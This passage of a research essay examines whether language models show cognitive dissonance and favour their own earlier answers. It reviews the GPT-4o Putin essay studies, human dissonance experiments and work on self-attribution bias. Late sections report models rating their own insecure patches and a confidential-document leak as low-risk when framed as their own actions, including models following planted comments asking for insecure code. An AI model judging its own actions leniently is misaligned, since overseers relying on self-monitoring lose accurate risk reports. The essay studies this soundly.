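That is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but the check is coarse. Claude gave nearly every essay close to 7 for clarity, so that rating could hardly separate better essays from worse ones, and two essays with the same four scores may make quite different arguments. A cleaner test would use prefills. The experimenter would place the same essay in the assistant turn after the "freely choose" prompt and after the order, then ask for the ratings. Because the essay would be identical, any remaining difference would have to come from the prompt.

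Lehr and colleagues report twelve pilots and say that most supported the choice effect, while a few with weaker wordings or other flaws supported it less clearly. Of the first three, two showed it. In the leadership pilot, choice made the ratings much lower after anti-Putin essays (d = 1.74) and had no effect after pro-Putin ones, whereas in Study 2 the direct effect was clearer for the pro-Putin essays. Study 2 had many conversations and a preregistered design, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect moved from one side to the other when the prompts changed, so it may depend more on the prompts than on choice itself.

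### The letter from Bern

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) make three objections in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to the journal that published the study.

Lehr and colleagues treat a context window effect as a rival explanation that they can rule out. Cummins and colleagues reply that it is simply how the system works, since any effect in a language model, including an effect of free choice, is a function of its context window. An appeal to selfhood instead tries to explain why this function has the shape it has.

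This is correct. Lehr and colleagues ruled out only the explanation that the essay's favourable or unfavourable tone alone carries over, which is narrower than their term suggests. The words "freely choose" are also part of the context. But pointing to the context is not evidence against a motive. Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue more generally, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, that calling models "just" next-token predictors settles nothing unless one says which capacity they lack.

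Cummins and colleagues next object that small and apparently irrelevant changes to a prompt's format or wording can alter a model's output dramatically, and nobody thinks this requires a self. They say Lehr and colleagues have given no reason to think the choice effect is any different.

This objection has some merit, because the two kinds of prompt differ in more than whether the model gets a choice. The free version mentions essays on both sides, says which the researchers are short of, and asks for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader". The order names one side three times and demands an essay for that side. A model might respond to the scolding tone or to the mention of the opposing essays. The Harvard article also reports replications with essays on the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, which make it less likely that the result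 is peculiar to Putin. But they don't rule out an effect of wording. To do that, the researchers would need to test many different ways of giving a choice and many of giving an order.

But arbitrary sensitivity doesn't explain the direction of the result. Study 2 found higher ratings after a favourable essay and lower ratings after an unfavourable one, and there is no reason to expect an irrelevant change in wording to produce both. So whatever matters in the prompt seems to change how much the essay affects the ratings.

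Cummins and colleagues base the third objection on new data. They argue that if the effect were dissonance, it should depend on the model having written the essay. They repeated Study 1 three times, comparing essays GPT-4o wrote with essays supplied in the user's message. They ran it first in the chat interface, then through the API (which other programs use to send requests to the model), and then with the whole exchange merged into a single text labelled as coming from the user or from the model. The ratings followed the essay's slant in every condition.

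This means Study 1 isn't evidence for a motive, though Lehr and colleagues had hardly claimed that it was. But it doesn't show that authorship makes no difference, because an effect can appear in both conditions and still be larger in one. The shift may also have different causes in the two conditions. A user who supplies a glowing essay about Putin seems to like him, and chat models tend to agree with their users. Most importantly, the letter doesn't repeat Study 2. The choice effect found there is the one result that a simple carry-over of tone doesn't predict, and Cummins and colleagues answer it only with the general point about prompts.

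In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they anthropomorphized the model, since their original paper refers to mimicry and disclaims sentience. They restate their two findings separately and present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in Cummins et al.'s letter. Their denial is fair about feelings but less convincing about the self, because they also argue in the original paper that if choice affects the model's consistency, an agent "must exist", at least as a point of reference. Further data on who wrote the essay can't establish that such an agent exists, because the letter's experiments and the argument about choice concern different things.

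Newer models are also easily swayed by text they didn't write. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), another party argued with the model before the researchers asked for its view again. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases when the persuader used relevant facts and in 65.7% when the persuader appealed to empathy. In the same study, models' behavior didn't always change along with their stated beliefs. Lehr and colleagues measured only stated ratings, and only in the conversation that contained the essay, so it's unclear whether anything beyond the ratings had changed.

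### Why a free choice might matter without a motive

General sensitivity to prompts could explain this behavior without a motive. A more specific explanation starts from the role-play view, in which the model infers an author from the text.

A transcript in which someone freely chooses to write an essay praising Putin suggests that the author rather likes him, while the same essay written after the words "I insist" suggests very little about the author. A good predictor should therefore rate Putin higher after the free choice, as a human reader would if asked to guess the author's opinion. This explanation doesn't require the predictor to feel discomfort or want anything. It is close to self-perception theory, which Lehr and colleagues list among the theories that could explain the human effect. Like the third view, it treats the essay as evidence about the author.

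Inference about the author doesn't explain everything. A predictor that reasoned this way should have moved very little under orders, but GPT-4o still showed three quarters of the gap. The results seem to require a carry-over of tone that doesn't depend on the circumstances, plus a smaller effect that does. The smaller effect could come from a need for consistency or from inference about the author, and Study 2 doesn't separate the two.

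A variation of the experiment would distinguish between inference and a motive to be consistent. GPT-4o would write the essay as Anna, a character in a story who either volunteers for the job or is assigned it by her boss, and then say how Anna would rate Putin. On the inference account, choice should affect Anna's rating about as much as it affected GPT-4o's own. If GPT-4o has a motive to be consistent, choice should affect its own rating more than Anna's.

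### How secure is the human effect

The argument from Study 2 assumes that free choice is a hallmark of the human motive. Lehr and colleagues write that attitude change in people is stronger, or only happens, when they believe they chose to act. Several decades of experiments support that claim, but the largest single test doesn't.

David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the essay experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own view after being told the choice was theirs, some wrote one without being given a choice, and some freely wrote an essay on a neutral subject. Afterward, the attitudes of the first two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but they did differ from those of the third group.

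People do seem to shift towards what they have just argued, as GPT-4o does, but the effect of choice, which was supposed to reveal the self, did not appear. Defenders of the theory can say that the choice was not convincing enough. Sebastian Pauer and colleagues (2024), whom Lehr and colleagues cite in support of the role of choice, propose in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* that experimenters give participants real control instead of an illusion of choice. They may be right, but the standard wording, the kind that Lehr and colleagues adapted for GPT-4o, would still be a poor way to bring out the motive in people.

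If the human choice effect is weak or absent, GPT-4o can't have copied its version from human behaviour, but it might have copied how people write about behaviour. Novels, court reports and psychology textbooks all treat a voluntary act as more revealing than a forced one, and a model could learn this from them whether or not essay writers in a laboratory change their minds that way. The effect would still come from human language, but this explanation doesn't require the model to have a drive to be consistent.

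Other work on people finds that the pull depends on remembering what one did. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) builds on experiments in which people choose between two items they had rated about equally, then rate them again. They rate the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower, but only when they correctly remember the choice. This is true of both healthy people and patients with amnesia. By this evidence, a person's commitment also disappears when the memory does, which narrows one difference between people and models. The paper also reports that the effect changes when people read quotations that praise self-consistency or inconsistency. It would be easy to show a model such quotations before it writes its essay.

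### Other models and other signs of a motive

GPT-4o is several generations old. No published study has repeated the choice experiment on a newer model or on another company's model, so the main evidence for the second view comes from one model in the autumn of 2024. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) examines "cognitive dissonance" in several models, including GPT-4o, but it uses the term to mean self-contradiction, which it reports finding. It is therefore not a replication, and its results show little about whether models have a drive to repair contradictions, except that any such drive often fails.

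Researchers have also used language models to play the participants in dissonance experiments. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), simulated people turn pegs and are then offered either $5 or $200 to tell the next participant that it was fun. The simulations test which built-in ways of making decisions reproduce the human results. Such studies model a theory of people, so a good match wouldn't show that the underlying language model has a motive to be consistent when it speaks as itself.

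One such result bears on the idea that something with a motive will try different ways to satisfy it. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put simulated people through the $1 and $20 experiment. In their written thoughts, the agents acknowledged their dissonance, but they did nothing to relieve it. The researchers then changed the prompts so that the agents could pick specific actions for reducing it. This is weak evidence about models that aren't simulating people, but it does show that a model can describe an inner conflict without looking for a way to resolve it.

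There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it takes itself to be. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), two of whom also worked on the Putin study, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. Through the API, where nothing told GPT-4o which model it was, it showed no preference for its own name. When the researchers added the line "You are ChatGPT", it paired the words in GPT's favour over Gemini 94% of the time. When the line said that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%, so it almost always favoured Gemini. Telling it to be neutral and unbiased did not remove the effect. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families behaved similarly, although the false identity sometimes only weakened the preference.

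The experiment makes the second view a little more plausible, since a model evidently can treat something as "me" and favour it, although the experiment tested liking for a name rather than standing by a statement. One line of text was enough to create this "me" or to make the model identify with a competitor instead, which fits a character defined by the transcript at least as well as it fits a stable self.

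The same trick would make a better test of the Putin result. An experimenter could have GPT-4o write the essay freely as ChatGPT, change the identity line, and then ask for the ratings. If the model is loyal to its own past choice, the extra shift in ratings from free choice should shrink once the essay is no longer its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found something similar with factual answers: the pull of a model's first answer disappeared when the model was told that another model had given it. The paper attributes this pull to a drive for self-consistency.

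## Third view: the model treats its earlier answer as evidence

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) also suggest another explanation for their result. A visible earlier answer may serve as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. If the transcript shows that the model answered "Yes", something probably pointed to "Yes", even if the model can no longer tell what it was. On this view, sticking to an answer is an inference that is reasonable up to a point.

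Psychologists had a similar dispute about people in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Bem's outside observer

In 1967 the social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed the self-perception theory mentioned earlier, according to which people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, students were paid $1 or $20 to tell someone that dull tasks were enjoyable. An outsider would think that the students who got $1 probably meant it, because hardly anyone lies for a dollar, but that the money was enough to explain why the students who got $20 said it.

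Bem had other students listen to a description of one participant and guess how much he had liked the tasks. They guessed higher for a man paid $1 than for one paid $20, and the real participants' ratings had differed in the same way. The listeners felt none of the participants' discomfort, so discomfort isn't necessary to explain the pattern. In a passage that the encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* quotes, Bem described such ratings as judgments in which "the observer and the observed happen to be the same individual".

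Both theories predict the same shifts in attitude, so Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper (1974) tried to manipulate the discomfort itself. They gave people an inert pill and told them that it would make them tense, relax them or have no effect. The participants then wrote an essay against their own views, some by choice and some without one. *Self perception theory* reports that those without a choice didn't change their attitudes, as both theories predict. Among those with a choice, people who expected the pill to make them tense didn't change their attitudes either. Dissonance theory can explain this, because people who blamed the pill for their tension had no need to relieve it by changing their attitudes. Bem's theory can't easily explain it, because these people had written the same kind of essay as the others, just as freely.

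Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance theory explains behaviour that goes against a person's attitude, while self-perception theory explains behaviour within the range of positions the person finds acceptable. GPT-4o's essays about Putin are probably closer to the cases covered by Bem's self-perception theory, since its ratings without an essay were almost exactly neutral.

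A placebo pill has no obvious counterpart for a language model. But if a model treats its earlier answer as evidence, it should give that answer only as much weight as its reliability warrants, and experimenters can test this without measuring discomfort.

### What an earlier answer is worth

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out how much weight people should give their own choices. In their model, someone decides whether a stimulus is moving left or right and then judges how likely the decision is to be correct. One internal signal drives the decision, and a second signal, X, is available when the person judges it. The two may differ, for example because the person's memory of the stimulus has faded. If d is the true direction and a is the person's choice, then

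confidence = P(a = d | X, a)

The probability is conditioned on the choice a along with the rest of the data. Fleming and Daw call this a second-order computation, and a person would use the same computation to judge whether someone else had chosen correctly. In a first-order account, a single signal both drives the choice and sets the confidence, so the choice adds no information.

Suppose a question has two options, a and b, that are equally likely at the start, and each look at it gives the right answer 75% of the time. If the first look gives b, the odds in favour of b are 3 : 1. A second, independent look multiplies these odds by 3 if it agrees and divides them by 3 if it doesn't.

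| The second look | Odds for b | Belief in b |
|---|---|---|
| Uses exactly the same information | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Agrees, but half the time merely repeats the first | 4.2 : 1 | 81% |
| Is independent and agrees | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| Is independent and disagrees | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Is independent, right 95% of the time, and disagrees | 3 : 19 | 14% |

In the first row, seeing the earlier answer should change nothing. Someone who treats it as new evidence counts the same evidence twice and raises their confidence from 75% to 90%.

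Fleming and Daw's simulations follow the same logic. When the second signal was perfectly neutral, the first-order model's confidence was 50%, while the second-order model's was about 70%, because it took into account that its choices were usually right. The choice counted for more as the second signal got noisier, and for less as the two signals became more alike. At the extreme, a person who has forgotten the evidence has only the decision to go on.

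This inference doesn't always make people more confident. An earlier choice that conflicts with the second look should lower confidence, as in the fourth row. Fleming and Daw predict that when people rate their confidence after deciding instead of before, they will be less confident on average, but their ratings will better separate right answers from wrong ones. They compared this prediction with an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Ratings made after the decision did separate right from wrong better, and average confidence was lower, though not significantly.

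### What a model could have forgotten

A language model often has less reason than a person to treat its own answer as evidence. Suppose the model gives answer b a probability of 75%, and the sampling program draws b using a random number unrelated to the question. On the next turn, the question is still in the input, and if the model arrives at 75% again, the draw gives it no new evidence.

The clearest exception is hidden reasoning. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 95% of the time after a long chain of thought but only 60% of the time without one, and the software removes the reasoning before the next turn. If the model now favours the other answer without reasoning, and we treat the two judgements as independent, the odds are still 38 : 3, or about 93%, that the earlier answer is right. Like Fleming and Daw's forgetful person, the model would do well to keep its answer.

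A model might also have learned a habit of trusting earlier statements. In human writing, the author of a page usually knows things that a reader doesn't, so the first sentences are good evidence about what is true. If a model applies that habit to its own output, it will count some evidence twice and give its answer too much weight, even if it has no wish to be consistent.

### Reliability and ownership

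If an earlier answer is evidence, its weight should depend on how often its source is right and how much the source's errors overlap with the model's own. If the model and another reader are each right 75% of the time, the other reader's answer deserves at least as much weight as the model's earlier answer, and possibly more, because a different reader is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. So if a model trusts its own answer more than one from an equally accurate source, inference is a poor explanation for that preference unless the model has reason to think the other source is less accurate.

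If a model knows that someone planted an answer without regard to the truth, it should give that answer no weight. If it knows that the experimenter always plants the wrong option, it should choose the other one. But a model with no sign of the planting has no reason to discount the answer, so accepting a prefill can be a sensible inference from misleading data.

Kumaran and colleagues judge models by the same arithmetic. Suppose a model is 75% confident in b, and a second model that is right 70% of the time recommends a. An ideal reasoner would then be about 56% confident in b. Their calculation gives no weight to the model seeing its own earlier answer, which is fair only if the model has all the information the second time that it had the first time.

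### When a choice reveals a preference

If people can learn what they like from their own choices, an experimenter can learn it from those choices too. An experimenter who ignores this can find a change of attitude where there was none. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) raised this objection to the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. In this design, also used in the amnesia studies described earlier, people rate items before and after choosing between two of them. For half a century psychologists took the chosen item's higher rating after the choice as a sign of dissonance.

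Chen and Risen's simplest example comes from an experiment on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. A child who liked three things equally, say an apple, a banana and a cherry, chose between the first two. If the child took the apple, the next choice was between the banana and the cherry. Children picked the item they had just rejected only 37% of the time. That is below 50%, but it is close to the one third we would expect if the children had slight preferences all along that never changed. Of the six possible orders of preference, three put the apple above the banana, and only one of those three also puts the banana above the cherry.

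Chen and Risen also offer a theorem that if ratings and choices both reflect stable preferences, and the ratings do so imperfectly, the chosen item's rating will rise on average relative to the rejected one's. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) argue in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be saved.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose after the first ranking and half after the second. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in total. In the second group they moved apart by 1.75 places, although these students did both rankings before they chose or knew that they would have to. In a second study, 100 students expected to keep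 the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places in the first group and 0.94 in the second, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

Choosing does seem to have some effect of its own. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four studies that controlled for the problem and found an average effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis. In a later meta-analysis of such designs, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) also concluded that choosing changes preferences.

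### The same objection to experiments with models

An experiment has this problem if it lets the model answer freely, sorts the conversations by answer, and then counts how often the model stands by what it said. Suppose a model choosing between options A and B gives A a probability of 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half. If an experimenter asks every question twice, in separate conversations, the model will repeat its answer 82% of the time without ever seeing it. An experimenter who expected 50% would mistake this for commitment. As noted earlier, a model that defends its own error may also only be making the same mistake twice.

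The objection largely doesn't apply to the Putin experiments. Chen and Risen note that essay studies avoid it when everyone makes the same supposedly free choice, and Lehr and colleagues' prompts steered GPT-4o towards a particular essay. The objection would apply only if the model had often refused and the researchers had dropped those conversations.

Kumaran and colleagues addressed this objection by hiding the model's first answer in some trials. They asked a question, recorded the model's answer and confidence, and then asked again in a transcript that either showed the answer or replaced it with "xx". The model kept its answer more often when the answer was visible. Its initial leanings can't explain the difference, because the questions and leanings were the same in both versions. The experiment is hard to run on people because they remember what they said.

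When Gemma 3 12B, an openly released Google model, was told that its answer had been removed and received no advice, its average confidence in its first choice barely changed. This suggests that the model didn't take the notice as a sign that something was wrong with the answer. It also suggests that the model had lost little information by the second look, in which case seeing the answer should have added little.

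The other remedy is to use an answer the model didn't choose. Izuma and Murayama describe a human version, in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations, but the screen only flashed nonsense letters for two milliseconds. Their choices couldn't reveal a preference, yet their liking for the destination they thought they had chosen still rose. Johansson and colleagues (2013) also showed, using choice blindness, that choices can affect later preferences. Dissonance could explain these results, but so could Bem's theory, since people who believe they chose something have evidence that they like it.

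### Where inference parts from mere continuation

The evidence view overlaps with the first view. A model that learned to predict text by well-informed authors would raise its estimate that 9677 is composite after reading "9677 is not prime", because such authors are usually right. It would make this inference by conditioning on the text, so the two views could describe the same computation.

Conditioning allows an earlier answer to have any effect, including a large effect from a worthless answer. If the model instead treats the answer as evidence, "91 is prime" should have less influence when its source is unreliable, and none once the user shows that 7 × 13 = 91. Repeating the answer three times should also add little if each reply came from much the same look at the question. If the model's defence got much stronger with each repetition, it would look more like the model was continuing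 a pattern in the text than weighing evidence.

This view also explains a model's confidence better than it explains its false supporting claims. Suppose a model takes "9677 is not prime" as conclusive. It can then infer that some prime up to 97 divides 9677, but not that 13 does, and GPT-4 rejected the claim about 13 when Zhang and colleagues asked about it separately. Treating the answer as evidence could make a model keep looking for a factor, but it doesn't justify writing down one that fails a simple check. Following the habits of mathematical prose could easily produce such a factor, because a sentence like "9677 is not prime" is usually followed by one.

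## Does it matter whether the answer is marked as the model's own?

Suppose an experimenter keeps the sentence "91 is prime" fixed and changes only who seems to have written it. The narrow version of the first view predicts that this will make no difference. The wide version allows a difference but doesn't predict its size. If models need to be consistent, a model should defend the sentence more when it appears to have written it, and this extra defense should disappear when the model is told that somebody else did. On the evidence view, a model should give an equally accurate model's answer at least as much weight as its own.

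An experimenter can change the apparent author of an answer in two ways. Explicit attribution states who wrote it, as in "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this". Implicit attribution relies on where the text appears, since anything in an assistant turn looks like the model's own writing. Studies by two research groups using these methods seem to conflict. Stating the author removed the effect in one study and made almost no difference in the other.

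### An answer the model can or cannot see

The main experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* used Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model gets about three quarters of such questions right. The researchers asked each question again with the model's first answer ("My answer is b") either visible or hidden. The second prompt also included advice from another language model, which the researchers invented so that they could control the advice. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was just "xx", and the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at one of six levels from 50% to 100%. The researchers ran every question in all 36 combinations.

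Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was visible and the advice was "xx", Gemma never changed its answer.

Part of this is harmless. A model that can't see its first answer is in effect answering again, and because the program picks tokens partly at random, it will sometimes choose the other option even with no new information. Showing the answer prevents this. But it also made Gemma overconfident. Without advice, Gemma's confidence was about right when the answer was hidden and on average 0.21 too high when it was visible, although the prompt contained no new information about the city.

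The drop in switching and the rise in confidence are one finding. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of "a" and "b" at the start of the final answer, rescaled to match Gemma's actual accuracy. The program picks the final answer using the same probabilities. So the 0.21 rise in confidence means that Gemma became more likely to write the same letter again, but Gemma need not have changed any separate judgement about the city.

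Three other models showed the same bias:

| Model | Fall in switching when the answer is visible, all advice | Switches after contrary advice, answer visible | Switches after contrary advice, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 39.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 36.2% | 81.8% |

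Without advice, GPT-4o switched in 35.2% of cases when its answer was hidden and in only 0.7% when the answer was visible. When the adviser disagreed, seeing its answer hardly reduced switching. If GPT-4o has a need to be consistent, a single sentence of disagreement is enough to override it, even though that is when one would expect it to matter. The two Gemma models and o1-preview were much more likely to keep a visible answer when the adviser disagreed.

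### Contrary advice counts for too much

Every model for which the researchers could measure the effect overreacted to disagreement. In the earlier example, contrary advice should lower a model's confidence from 75% to about 56%. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, which would take it to about 27% in this example. The factor was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. Advice that agreed with Gemma 3 12B moved its confidence by about the right amount, with a factor of 1.1.

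Gemma even followed advice that was no better than chance. When its own answer was hidden and the adviser was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, Gemma switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 0.77. The threshold was 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%.

When the answer was visible, the model's bias towards it masked some of this overreaction. After subtracting the average boost that Gemma got from seeing its answer, the researchers still found that contrary advice counted twice as much as it should. They conclude that the bias towards the model's own visible answer and the oversensitivity to contradiction are separate effects. They suggest that the oversensitivity may come from training on human preferences, which can make models too deferential. A motive to be consistent can explain only the bias towards the visible answer,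 and for GPT-4o the oversensitivity was usually stronger.

### Copying, facts in the prompt, and another author

Gemma does process the question again rather than just copying the letter. The researchers tested this with a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma moved away from the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the transcript contained its real answer. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though this figure averages over all the kinds of advice, some of which may have supported the planted answer.

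Another possibility is that a model gives text in its input priority over facts it has to retrieve from its weights. The researchers therefore invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 pairs of city and latitude into the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both there to read. Gemma got 76.0% of these questions right, and it changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the facts being hard to get at. (The paper isn't consistent about its size here. According to the main text it doesn't differ significantly from the original bias, and according to the supplement it is significantly smaller.)

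In the most important control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model "of similar size". Gemma switched away from that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias isn't just anchoring on any visible answer.

How much this shows depends on where the "other model's" answer appeared. The supplement prints only the user's second message, which begins by telling the model that it can see the original answer "above". It marks the changed wording in that message and mentions no change to the previous turn, so the answer probably stayed in the assistant turn, introduced by "My answer is". In that case, the transcripts were identical until the user's second message, and a sentence in that message cancelled the effect of the assistant label. That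 would be strong evidence against the narrow claim, because the same letter in the same place biased the model strongly when the user attributed it to Gemma and not at all when the user attributed it to another model. If the researchers instead moved the answer to the user's message, the control changed both its position and its stated author, and we can't tell which change removed the bias.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the evidence view. Gemma should have given some weight to an answer from a model of its own size, but it gave none, and it gave a lot of weight to its own earlier answer, which told it nothing new. An ideal reasoner would do roughly the reverse. One possible reason is that the message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt contained no such warning about Gemma's own answer. A better test would give both sources the same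 accuracy, say 75%, and check whether Gemma still favoured its own answer.

### The same code in a new conversation

Developers often have a model check its own work, for instance by asking a coding assistant whether the change it has just written is safe to accept. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role. The model gave a rating from 0 to 10 for how correct or how risky a piece of code or an action was, and the researchers varied how the code or action appeared:

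- In the baseline, it stood in the user's message in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, it stood in an assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model wrote it and rated it within one reply.

For correctness, they used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, where each project's tests show whether a patch (a change to the code) works. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

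GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one good and one broken patch, it ranked them wrongly about one time in a hundred when the patches came from the user, and eight to eleven times when they were in its own turn. The extra points went mainly to broken patches. An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that only reads the code, but it makes the comparison easier to interpret, because GPT-5 evidently could tell its bad patches from its good ones. It didn't use that knowledge when the patches were in its own turn, just as GPT-4 didn't use its knowledge about the invalid flights that it could recognize in a new session.

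Ratings of risk moved in the same direction. The researchers planted code comments that appeared to be from the maintainers and asked for insecure practices, then kept the patches in which the model complied. In one setting, models approved such a patch five times as often when it appeared to be their own work. In a simulated office where the model could forward confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 when shown it in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. The computer-use results exclude cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action.

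Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning did weaken it in some cases. They suggest this happened because the software removes the chain of thought before the rating, and removing a long one leaves a patch that looks less like something the model would have written directly.

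A commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *Self-Attribution Bias* wondered how much of the effect comes from the rated text appearing twice in the input. Repetition can't explain the effect in the paper's prompt for rating a previous patch, because the patch appears there only once and the user refers back to it as "the above patch".

### Whether the model has to have written it

Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches. The gap between the previous-turn format and the baseline was largest when a model rated its own patch. When it rated another model's patch, the gap was usually small or absent. If the previous-turn format were just a worse way to ask for ratings, it should have inflated them for every model's patches.

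This is good evidence that the origin of the text matters, with two reservations. First, the paper's AUROC comparison between a model's own code and another's also changes the judge. GPT-5 rated GPT-5's patches in one case, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them in the other, scoring 0.99 in both formats. Second, the comparison over all pairs of models avoids this problem, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, the previous-turn format presents the patch as the model's own whoever wrote it, but an appendix describes experiments in which the model "is told the output was generated by a different model". If the model was told this, the small gaps for pairs of different models may come from that statement, much as in Kumaran and colleagues' control, rather than from the code.

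Other results show that models can go easy on text they didn't write. The models hadn't generated the 200 computer-use situations, which include phishing emails and fake system warnings, but their ratings still shifted when the action appeared as their own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, found that models rated clicking on a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters had forced them to click on it. However, when ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed essays they hadn't written, seven became harsher on average. Gemma 3 27B had the largest shift towards harsher ratings, at 2.42 points on the ten-point scale.

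Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a clear effect with planted answers. For multiple-choice questions with four options, they placed each option in either the assistant turn or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Only one option per question was right, so most of the planted answers were wrong, and the model would not have given many of them itself.

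Six openly released models were more confident in the same answer when it stood in the assistant turn than when it came from the user. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". The increase varied considerably between models. On the stated percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, the increases on the three measures were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. An ideal judge's confidence in the four options would add up to 100%. The average total for the six open models was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they stood in the assistant turn.

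The effect was larger when the models stated their confidence in words. This fits the claim in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), although that claim is about reported confidence in general, not planted answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain their result much as the third view would. A model may treat having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. Here that evidence was misleading, because an experimenter had inserted the answer, but nothing in the transcript revealed this. They also point out that sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, should have made models more confident in the user's answers, which is the opposite of what they found. However, the prompt that asks for a percentage refers to "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version, so explicit and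 implicit attribution changed together.

In Khullar and colleagues' study, most patches by other models didn't get the benefit that the planted answer got here. A likely reason is that an answer such as "B" has no style that could reveal another author. A fifty-line patch contains hundreds of small choices, and a model may assign a low probability to many of them.

### Why a stated author matters in one study and not the other

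Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit attribution. They put the same insecure patch in the user's message each time and told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or named no author. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale across these versions. Implicit attribution to the model itself lowered the ratings much further, so a lack of room on the scale can't explain the small differences. They conclude that explicit wording does not reliably produce the bias.

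For Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, a few words about another author were enough to remove it. The two experiments look contradictory only as long as one ignores where the text stood:

| Position of the text | Stated author | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | The model itself, or nobody | Bias in both studies |
| Assistant turn (probably) | Another model | No bias (Kumaran and colleagues) |
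| User's message | The model itself | Ratings close to those with no stated author (Khullar and colleagues) |
| User's message | Another model, or nobody | The baseline (Khullar and colleagues) |

Kumaran and colleagues used wording to deny that the model had written an answer the transcript implied was its own, while Khullar and colleagues used wording to attribute an answer to the model when the transcript didn't imply it. The findings are consistent if the bias occurs only when the answer appears in the assistant turn and nothing disclaims the model's authorship.

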